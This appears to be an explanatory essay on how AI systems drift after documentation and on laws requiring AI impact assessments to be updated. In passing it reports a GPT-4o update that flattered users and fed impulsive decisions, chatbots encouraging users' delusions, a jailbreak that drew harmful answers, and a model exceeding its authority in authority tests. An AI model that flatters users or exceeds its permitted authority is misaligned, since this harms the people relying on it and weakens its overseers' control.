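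Court review is missing from their history too. The Atomic Energy Commission reformed its late statements only after it lost a lawsuit. Metcalf and colleagues (2022) argue that the public can use the courts to hold environmental assessments to a minimum standard, while people harmed by algorithms have much more trouble getting a hearing. Their example is Robert Williams, who sued for compensation and policy changes after a false arrest in Detroit that involved facial recognition. He could sue because the arrest injured him personally. People who object to the biased photos used to train such a system usually have no similar claim.

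Metcalf and colleagues therefore want the public to have a legal right to see and contest assessments. The EIS record supports them on enforcement, but it also suggests that this right could make agencies less candid. If opponents can quote a changelog in court, the housing office may write "improved model performance" rather than admit that the software misjudged single parents for a month. A law could reduce this risk by requiring specific entries, such as the error rate before and after each change, and by punishing a missing entry more severely than an honest report of a mistake.

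Gilbert and colleagues suggest another way to keep the developer from having sole control of the triggers. In one of their examples, a group of affected people has the power to demand an audit. The city could write this power into its contract with the software vendor and give it to a tenants' association. The tenants would also need regular figures on appeals and waiting times to know when to demand an audit.

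## 2023 to 2026: how AI systems change after they are documented

A rule for updating a document works only if someone notices that the system has changed. People who rely on an AI system often cannot see a change to it, whereas anyone can see that a dam is thirty feet higher. The company that changed the AI system also may not be the one that wrote the document.

Suppose the housing office also offers applicants a chatbot that explains its rules. A vendor builds the chatbot on a large developer's language model, which it reaches through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The developer has published a model card. The vendor writes the chatbot's instructions, and the office puts the chatbot on its website.

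### A fixed version and a product that keeps its name

Developers often let customers request a model by either of two kinds of name. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to a snapshot that customers expect the developer to leave unchanged. A name such as gpt-5-chat-latest refers to whichever version the developer currently prefers, so the model can change from one day to the next. Consumer products such as ChatGPT also keep their names while the models inside them change.

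A card written for one snapshot of a model stays accurate for that snapshot. It misleads only when a reader applies it to a later version, or to a product that has switched to one. An old model can keep running alongside its successor, whereas once an agency raises a dam, the lower dam described in the EIS no longer exists.

But customers cannot always stay with an old version. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a commentary on changes in OpenAI's models, reports that in 2023 the company kept its snapshots for only a few months. New versions also arrive quickly. ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests for AI, lists results for GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 between 9 July and 17 November 2026. A vendor that always used OpenAI's newest model would have switched three times in just over four months.

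### Who makes each change, and who can see it

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Its system prompt is a set of standing instructions that it receives before each conversation. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and elicitation means drawing out abilities that a model already has. A change in any of these can make a different part of the document wrong:

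| Change | Who makes it | Who can see it | What may stop being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | The developer | The developer, and customers who test for it | Test scores and error rates |
| New system prompt | The developer or the vendor | Whoever wrote it, unless they publish it | The description of the product's tone and of what it refuses |
| Altered safeguards | The developer or the vendor | Their staff; users may notice more or fewer refusals | The share of dangerous requests that the system blocks |
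| New tools or memory | The developer, the vendor or a user who turns them on | Users see the feature but not its effect on risk | The list of things the system cannot do or does not store |
| Fine-tuning | A customer | The customer, and the developer if the training runs on its computers | Safety results, and the account of the training data |
| New users and uses | The public | The developer, through usage records | The intended uses and the groups affected |
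| Better elicitation | Anyone with access to the model | Whoever finds the method, and anyone they tell | A finding that the model lacks an ability |

The first five change the system itself, as raising a dam changes a dam project. New users and uses are closer to what the 1978 NEPA regulations called new circumstances. Better elicitation gives new information about an unchanged model, so even a card for a fixed snapshot can turn out to be wrong.

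The company that runs a model can also change the model's behavior by accident. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16 percent of requests, and a fault that put stray characters into answers. Customers were still using the same address for the model, so they had no obvious sign that anything had changed.

### Two versions of GPT-4

The best-known evidence on retraining comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, who gave the same tasks to OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4:

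| Task for GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", a type defined by their digits | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Answering sensitive questions that it should refuse | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answering opinion survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Writing code that passes its tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| The same code after removing any extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
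| Answering medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answering multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Some of these changes were improvements. When Chen and colleagues put the sensitive questions inside a popular "jailbreak", a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, the March version answered 78 percent of them and the June version answered 31 percent. A card with the March figures would have made the June version look more dangerous than it was.

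Random variation cannot explain differences this large. Chen and colleagues checked this on GPT-3.5, an older model, by giving each version the opinion survey twice. The March version's answers differed between the two runs on 2.8 percent of the questions and the June version's on 7.0 percent, but 27 percent of the answers changed from March to June.

The loudest dispute was over a test of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues asked only about primes. GPT-4 identified 97.6 percent of the 500 numbers correctly in March and 2.4 percent in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that a model could score nearly full marks by always answering "prime". It reported a second test, on 500 composite numbers, in which the March version called almost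 all of them prime and the June version called almost everything composite. These results suggest that neither version could really do the task, and that OpenAI had only changed which answer the model usually gave.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test, which produced the figures in the table. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50 percent on this mixture. The March version's score of 84 percent does not necessarily contradict the critics, because the two teams chose different composites. The critics left out those with any factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about four-fifths of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could therefore have recognized many of them even if it did poorly on harder cases.

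The critics argued more broadly that a model's behavior can change a great deal while its abilities stay the same. Developers rarely repeat the long initial training that gives a model its abilities, but they fine-tune it regularly, and fine-tuning can suppress an ability or bring it out. The coding results support this. The June version wrote correct code more often, but it put formatting marks around the code that made the program fail unless someone removed them.

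The difference between what a model can do and what it does matters less to a reader who wants to know how a product will behave. If the housing office's vendor had fed GPT-4's code straight into another program, that program would have stopped working in June, whatever the model could still do. The critics agreed that a change in behavior could affect users in much the same way as a loss of capability. But the difference is essential to a claim about danger, because a model that no longer displays a harmful ability may still have it.

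Both versions had dates in their names, so a card describing the March version would have remained accurate for that version. But it could have misled people who knew only that they were using "GPT-4". The programmer Simon Willison told a reporter that the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here" (Willison, 2023).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two years later OpenAI documented an unwanted change of its own. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had already made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness without changing its name. The company rolled out another update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

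According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes that had each looked beneficial probably combined to make the model sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreement, and the new reward weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, along with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Its experts talked to the model, and a small group of ordinary users tried it. The automated results generally looked good and the users liked the model. Some of the experts thought it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. Updates did not have to pass a test for sycophancy, though OpenAI had researchers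 working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT users had at least three versions of GPT-4o within a week, all under the same name.

OpenAI publishes system cards for what it calls "big new launches". It expected this update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. In its account of the episode, OpenAI does not mention revising GPT-4o's system card.

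A revised card probably would not have warned anyone before the release. OpenAI could have rerun every automated test it had and published mostly good results, because none of them measured sycophancy. A changelog like the one in a Reward Report would have been more useful, since an outsider reading it might have asked what a thumbs-up would teach the model. After the episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to block releases over behavior problems, and to announce even small updates with their known limitations.

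### Looking for changes from outside

Customers and researchers usually have to detect a change from the model's answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap way to do this. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The researchers sent models the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first piece of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, so the researchers compared each day's average with the next and counted only large shifts. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and checking a model hourly for a year would cost about 14 cents.

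Researchers followed 189 endpoints, the addresses at which customers reach a model, for up to several months each. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one for every 14 months of observing a single endpoint. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which suggests that a developer can keep a version stable if it wants to. One affected GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service.

Of the 37 changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. These models can change even though their weights are public, because many customers rent them from a hosting company, which can compress a model to save money or replace the software that runs it. The developer who wrote the card may not know about these changes. If the housing office's vendor rented such a model, it could read an accurate card from the developer and still receive different answers from the host.

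Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies. Two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and it works only where a company reveals the probabilities. These were available for 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models.

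A small shift in probabilities may not matter to users, but how a chatbot responds to delusions plainly does. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined this behavior. In each conversation, a second AI model played a person with delusions or conspiracy theories for 20 turns, and graders recorded how often the chatbot encouraged the ideas or pushed back. Another team had tested gpt-5-chat-latest in August 2025 and found about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. By early October, under the same model name, helpful behavior outweighed harmful behavior by a similar factor.

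The comparison covers only 14 scenarios, and the two teams ran their tests separately. But a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the change, because GPT-4o's results through the API were about the same on both dates. The change here was an improvement, so anyone still relying on the August results would have underestimated the model.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the ChatGPT website, where most people have their conversations. GPT-4o behaved harmfully almost twice as much through the API, and it referred people to outside help 40 times as often on the website. OpenAI offers these API versions so that researchers can evaluate the models in its app. Researchers who tested GPT-4o through the API would have misjudged the product even on the day of its release.

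Some studies have tracked ChatGPT over time, and others have compared the moral values of successive versions of 14 models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that none of these studies reports the smallest change it could have detected. A study that finds no drift may therefore have missed a small but important change.

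### Instructions, safeguards and memory

Retraining a model takes preparation, but a company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, as OpenAI did on that Sunday night. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered prompt. xAI attributed two of them to rogue employees and one to a bad update. A model card would not have shown any of these changes, because the underlying model was the same.

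Safeguards are harder to track from outside. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 had started refusing sensitive questions more often. They thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer, but they could observe only the refusals. A vendor in the same position would not know whether the protection was built into the model, and so would carry over to a new product, or came from a filter that someone could turn off.

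Test results may also exclude the effect of safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time "without production safeguards". This rate shows what the safeguards have to prevent, but it is not the rate ordinary users would experience. A rate with the safeguards on would describe the product better until someone loosened them. A card that gave both rates would help readers judge how much depends on the safeguards.

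Memory lets a chatbot use what a person told it in earlier conversations, so the same model can behave differently with two people on the same day. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats without memory, which made their tests easier to compare but less like the experience of someone who has confided in ChatGPT for months.

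### Fine-tuning by customers, and new uses

Suppose the vendor fine-tunes the developer's model on 5,000 old emails from the housing office so that it answers in the office's style. The developer ran the safety tests reported in its card before this training. Chauvin and colleagues cite 2024 research by Qi and others, which found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the customer does not intend it. The vendor would have to repeat the tests to know whether the emails had that effect, but it may not have the test questions or a reason to ask for them.

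Customers fine-tune models on a very large scale. In 2025, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had about two million models, many of them fine-tuned versions of others. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67 percent had a model card. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model without a card has only the original developer's card, which describes the model before the extra training.

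A document can also go out of date because people find a new use for the system. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. Flattery can do far more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. The developer learns of such a shift long before outsiders do because it holds the usage records.

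The housing office bought the chatbot to explain its rules, and the chatbot's assessment would cover wrong answers about income limits. Applicants might then start asking it whether to leave a violent partner before a new apartment is ready. A rule that required a new assessment only after a technical change would not apply, because nobody has altered the software.

### One model with scores of 70.3 and 100 percent

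ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar video games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, with a score of 100 percent. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 percent for the same model on the organization's standard setup.

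The two runs used the same weights but different harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on an earlier model, explains both harnesses. That model scored 62.7 percent on one and 99.9 percent on the other. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories.

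ARC Prize now reports scores from both the standard harness and the adapted one, and both are reasonable measures. It uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and the adapted one to learn how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for promoting the higher score.

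GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 7.8 percent on the official setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Comparing that with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent suggests a jump of 92 points in two months, but the two scores come from different setups. On the standard harness the jump was 55 points, which is still very large.

A model's score can vary with its settings even when the harness stays the same. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to low and 62.7 percent at the maximum. A card should therefore report the harness and settings with each score, just as a fish count should be reported with the season and place.

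People can also find better ways to elicit a model's abilities after its developer has published results. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the company's existing models tripled their scores with two settings, one that retains reasoning and one that condenses old material. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 percent. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes how an outside team used its own harness to finish every level with the same model, though the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

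This is harmless for a video game. But when a system card reports that a model failed to carry out a cyberattack, readers may conclude that the model is unable to do so. The result remains true for the model, harness and effort setting tested, but that conclusion can become false if an outsider builds a better harness six months later, even though the developer has changed nothing and has no new version to document. A developer can reduce this risk by testing with the best harness it can build and reporting the result as the most the model has achieved so far, not as the limit of its abilities.

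### How well developers maintain model cards

Researchers have studied whether cards exist and what they contain more than whether developers revise them. The median card on Hugging Face in 2025 had 238 words, too few for detailed test results under several setups. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that graded cards from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least downloaded. This is somewhat reassuring, because most users rely on popular models, but a good grade does not mean a card is current.

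*ES-Trace* (2026) compares what developers of code-writing models disclosed about ethical sourcing, including carbon emissions, from one release to the next. Disclosures changed greatly in 6.9 percent of the comparisons between neighboring releases. These changes occurred when developers rewrote the model card and had little to do with how far apart the releases were. A developer may therefore carry much of the old text over to a new model, which is misleading if the facts have changed.

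Of 40 distinct changes in disclosure, 19 appeared only in the technical reports that the cards referred to. Thirteen of these were improvements and six were losses. The reports for the first two generations of OLMo, a family of open models, contained full evidence on emissions, but those for OLMo 3 and 3.1 contained none. None of the four cards had any emissions evidence, so comparing the cards would not have revealed this change.

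These studies compare different models, or different releases of one model. To learn whether developers keep cards current, researchers would have to follow the same cards for a year or more and record whether each one changed when the system did. Hourly monitoring like that of Chauvin and colleagues could date suspected changes, and researchers could then check whether the developer or the hosting company had disclosed them.

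## By 2026: when the law requires an AI impact assessment to be redone

Developers mostly decide for themselves when to update a model card. Public offices that use software to make decisions about people may have less freedom, because several governments require them to assess the software's effects in advance, and some also require them to revisit the assessment. As with supplements to an environmental impact statement, a change usually has to be significant before the assessment must be revisited, and someone has to decide whether the change is significant.

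Suppose a benefits office handles 50,000 applications a year with software that approves or refuses each one. Before using the software, the office assessed it and found that it wrongly refused 4 percent of applications, or 2,000 a year. The vendor then retrains the model on newer cases. The software still does the same job with the same kinds of data. But it now wrongly refuses 5 percent of applications, or 2,500 a year, so 500 more people a year miss out on money they are entitled to.

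The office could call this a rise of one percentage point or a 25 percent increase in wrongful refusals. Both are correct, but the first makes the change sound much less significant.

The office may not notice the change, because it learns of a wrongful refusal only if someone appeals or a caseworker rechecks the file. If one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals and wins, successful appeals rise from 200 to 250 a year, or about four more a month. If caseworkers recheck 1,000 random decisions from each version, they will find about 40 wrongful refusals before the retraining and 50 after it, and chance could easily produce that gap. They would need to recheck about 6,700 decisions from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. The new version would take seven weeks to make that many decisions, and by then it would have wrongly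 refused nearly 70 more people than the old one would have.

### Six duties compared

The rules depend on where the office is and who runs it. Canada has a directive for federal departments. The European Union has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and the AI Act, whose rules for uses such as deciding on benefits take effect on 2 December 2027. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office covers US federal agencies, and a Colorado law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

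| Rule | What triggers an update | Who decides first | Is the new version public? | Who can challenge a failure | Must use stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A schedule, or a change in functionality or scope | The department | Yes | The Treasury Board; applicants can contest their own decisions | Not automatically |
| GDPR | A change in risk | The organization using the data | No | Data protection authorities and affected people | If an authority or court orders it |
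| AI Act: fundamental rights assessment | Information that is out of date | The office | Public bodies publish a summary | National authorities; anyone may complain to them | Not just because the assessment is old |
| AI Act: substantial modification | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The vendor | Mostly not | National authorities; anyone may complain to them | The changed version needs a new check before use |
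| US federal memo | A schedule, and changes during the system's life | The agency | Not the full assessment | The White House budget office | Yes, if the agency lacks the required safeguards and has no waiver |
| Colorado's law | A material update, which requires a notice but no assessment | The developer | Not necessarily | Only the attorney general | If a court orders it |

### Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to publish an algorithmic impact assessment before it puts a system into use. The department must review and update the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes. In 2021 the directive required an update only after such a change. The schedule is an improvement, since an assessment can go out of date even if nobody changes the system. But the directive does not set the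 interval, so a department could choose a long one.

In the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, significant changes include upgrading a system's analytical capabilities, applying it to a different group of clients and using it for another service. Security patches, routine maintenance and "model retraining that does not significantly impact the analytical capabilities or functioning" are not significant. The guide uses these examples to explain when a system from before April 2020 comes under the directive. Newer systems need a new and updated assessment after "significant modifications", and a department would probably use the same examples to decide which modifications are significant.

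The benefits office could defend either answer. It could argue that the retraining was routine because the software has the same functions as before. The better reading is that software functions differently if it wrongly refuses 25 percent more people. But the department decides which reading applies. The directive requires the department to monitor outcomes but sets no error rate at which it must act.

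Even a new assessment might not show the 500 extra refusals. Mehta and colleagues noted that the Canadian form asks only whether a department has documented processes for handling unexpected effects. A department could answer yes both before and after the retraining. Since most of the form is multiple choice, it might truthfully repeat all its answers and receive the same risk score.

The risk score determines how much outside scrutiny a system gets. At the two highest of the four levels, a human must make the final decision. A department's deputy head must approve a level III system before use, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed requiring approval for each updated assessment too. That requirement would at least make a named official responsible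 for deciding that nothing important had changed.

Another provision could make the change much easier to detect. Departments must keep every released version of the commercial software they use, and the government reserves the right to test it. An auditor could run the old and new versions on the same applications and look only at the cases where the results differ. If they differed for 1,500 of the year's 50,000 applications, caseworkers could recheck those 1,500 and learn how the number of wrongful refusals had changed, without a large random sample.

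A person who loses benefits can challenge the decision, ultimately in court. If they win, they get a new decision, but the model may not change. A department that fails to update its assessment faces discipline within the government, but outsiders cannot demand that discipline. The directive also excludes some institutions entirely, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the Canada Child Benefit.

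There appears to be no count of how many published assessments departments have revised. Such a count would be the best evidence of how well the duty works, but it would mean little without the dates on which each system changed. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that the federal police and the employment, transportation and veterans' departments had all completed assessments. She also describes how the Treasury Board Secretariat repeatedly revised the assessment form, including its criteria and the way it scores risk. These revisions do not show that departments went back to their answers, but they give departments another reason to do so, because the same answers might now produce a different score.

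### Data protection assessments in the European Union

Under the GDPR, an organization must assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, which includes many automated decisions about benefits. The organization must review the assessment when necessary, and "at least when there is a change of the risk". This trigger is broader than Canada's list of changes because it depends on the risk itself.

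Of the rules in force in December 2026, the GDPR is clearest on the benefits example. The office can hardly argue that the risk is unchanged when 500 more eligible people a year lose their benefits, so it must review its assessment if it knows about the errors.

However, a review may not amount to a new assessment. Under the regulation, the organization must check whether its use of the data still matches the assessment. An office that predicted a 4 percent error rate and found a different one would have to correct the software or the assessment. If the assessment said only that some eligible people might be refused, the office could conclude that the assessment was still accurate. An agency that predicts "some reduction" in salmon can conclude the same about its prediction.

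The office need not publish the original assessment or the review, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it carried out either one. Applicants can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court, and the authority can demand the documents. It can also restrict or ban the use of the data, which in practice would stop the office from using the software. Each country decides whether the authority may fine public bodies.

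### The AI Act's delayed duties

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for benefits software and the other uses listed in its Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to its preamble, the technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance, which made the act more burdensome than expected. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The rules for Annex III uses will now start on 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

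From then on, a public office must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The office must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be affected, the specific risks of harm, how people will oversee the system, and what the office will do if something goes wrong. Private companies that provide public services have the same duty, as do some banks and insurers. If the office considers any of this information out of date, it must update the information.

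Public bodies must also put a summary of the assessment in an EU database and keep the entry up to date. The database is mostly open to the public, so a welfare rights group could check whether the summary changed after a software update. The act does not expressly require the assessment to include the error rate, so the summary may leave it out.

The vendor must also check, before it sells a high-risk system, that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new check. A change counts as substantial if the vendor did not plan for it in the original check and it affects whether the system meets the requirements, or if it alters the system's intended purpose.

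The retraining did not change the purpose of the benefits software, so the answer depends on the vendor's earlier documents. The vendor's instructions must state the system's accuracy. If they gave a wrongful refusal rate of 4 percent and the vendor had not planned for retraining, a rate of 5 percent probably calls for a new check. If the vendor had described the retraining in advance and allowed error rates up to 6 percent, a new check is probably not needed. The office could also take on the vendor's duties if it substantially modified the system itself.

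The act's monitoring rules may do more for applicants than either assessment. The vendor must collect performance data throughout the system's life, and must correct or withdraw a system that no longer meets the requirements. The office must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. A rise in errors from 4 to 5 percent might not be enough by itself to require suspension, since the office had already accepted a system that made 2,000 errors a year. The rise would be more serious if most of the 500 extra refusals affected people with disabilities.

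To find that out, the office needs to know which applicants have disabilities, but EU law restricts the use of such data. The original act allowed vendors of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extend this permission to organizations that use such systems, with similar safeguards, and their preamble mentions biased eligibility tools as an example of the problem.

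A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor therefore has a reason to leave an old design alone, or to describe changes to it as minor. The owners of the old uranium mines near the Grand Canyon had a similar advantage.

### US federal agencies

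In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to apply its safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, which generally include decisions on federal benefits. The agency must assess the system before using it and update the assessment periodically. The assessment must state when and how the next reassessment will take place.

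The memo also requires agencies to keep checking for worse performance and for changes in the system or its setting. If the benefits office belonged to a federal agency, it would have to look for a decline like the one in the example and respond to it. But the memo sets no numerical threshold between a small decline and a large one, so the agency would decide whether to redo the assessment at once or wait for the scheduled date.

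An agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks the required safeguards, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Only the budget office and the agency itself can enforce this rule, though it sounds stricter than Canada's directive. An applicant can appeal a refusal but has no obvious way to make the agency reassess the model. The memo also does not cover state governments, which decide who qualifies for food stamps and most Medicaid coverage.

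### Colorado drops the assessment and keeps the notice

Colorado passed a stronger rule in 2024 but never applied it. Businesses that used high-risk AI would have had to assess it every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the state dropped the annual assessments before the law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the replacement on 14 May, and a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law.

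The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires no impact assessment, but a developer must tell its customers about a "material update" within a reasonable time. The term covers a new version that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or its performance in its intended use. It excludes bug fixes and routine maintenance that have no such effect.

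The retraining in the example probably counts, so the vendor would have to notify the benefits office. The office would not have to test the new version, publish anything or consult the applicants. The notice could still be useful, because if the office knows when the update happened, it can start rechecking refusals that week.

The law also lets applicants learn which version of the software the office used. Within 30 days of a refusal influenced by the software, the office must explain the software's role and how to request more information, including the version number if there is one. One applicant can do little with that number, but a legal aid group that helps hundreds of people could compare how often refusals involving version 3 and version 4 are overturned on appeal, and might notice the change before the office did. Applicants can also ask for a human review, though only "to the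 extent commercially reasonable".

The law has two gaps for public offices. An organization that develops software only for its own use is not a "developer", so nobody has to send a notice when an office retrains a model it built itself. The law also covers decisions about public benefits, but it applies to a "person doing business in Colorado". A state agency may not fit that description, though a contractor that runs a benefits program for the agency more clearly does.

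Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must usually give the organization 60 days to do so, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. In those 60 days, the retrained model would wrongly refuse about 80 more people than the old one. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 to implement the act in the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff, but with so little staff time the department will probably investigate very few organizations.

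The attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for that hearing, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that the promise is not binding and that the office had not defined the phrase. The complaint is fair, since businesses would have only weeks to study the final rules, but the promise makes it unlikely that a vendor would be punished for one late notice.

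California has kept assessments for businesses. Its privacy rules require a business to review the risk assessment for a covered use of personal data at least every three years and to update it within 45 days of a material change. These deadlines are more definite than any of the triggers in the table, but they would not help the applicants in the example. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that California's rules on automated decisions apply only to businesses above certain thresholds and, unlike Colorado's, do not cover public benefits.

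### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach to medical devices that contain AI. Normally, a company needs new permission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Seeking permission each time would be slow for software that is regularly retrained to improve it. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI software two years later.

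Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan would have three parts:

- A description of the changes, such as retraining the model on images from two new brands of scanner.
- A protocol for making them, which covers where the images will come from, how the company will retrain and test the model, what result it must achieve and how it will tell hospitals about the new version. For example, the model might have to detect at least 90 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of scans.
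- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make these changes without asking again. A version that detects only 88 percent of strokes fails the test, so the company may not release it under the plan. The company needs new permission for an important change that the plan does not describe, such as using the software to look for tumors.

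The plan resembles the salmon threshold at the dam, except that the device maker tests each version before any patient depends on it. The dam's operator responds after the fish have declined. The plan also goes out of date more slowly than an ordinary assessment, because it describes the limits every future version must meet instead of one version's results.

The benefits office could put a similar plan in its contract. The vendor could retrain the model every three months, but would have to test each version on 10,000 past applications for which caseworkers had established the right answer. The original model would wrongly refuse about 400 of them. The contract could set a limit of 440 wrongful refusals, to allow for chance. The retrained model would make about 500, so it would almost certainly fail the test. The office would never use it, and nobody would have to argue about whether the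 change was significant.

The limit has to stay fixed. If the contract let each version be half a percentage point worse than the one before, four updates could each pass their test and together raise the error rate from 4 to 6 percent. The software would then wrongly refuse 1,000 more people a year than at the start.

### What such a plan misses

As with the housing software, a test on past applications can miss problems that appear later. If a large factory closes and thousands of its former workers apply with unusual severance payments, the model may refuse many of them even though it passed the test in the spring. A change in the benefit rules could also make the test's answers wrong. The plan must therefore set a date or event after which the office must replace the test cases, and someone still has to check real decisions.

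The overall error rate can also stay the same while the errors shift from one group to another. The model might wrongly refuse 400 of the 10,000 test applicants both before and after retraining, while the number of those 400 who have disabilities doubles from 60 to 120. A plan with a limit for each group would catch this, but only for the groups it lists. The test would not capture delays, confusing letters or people who give up before applying.

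Under a plan, the FDA does not review the results of each update before release, so it relies on the company to run the tests honestly and report problems later. A public summary can explain which changes the agency has allowed, but a patient who reads it may not be able to tell which of them the company has made.

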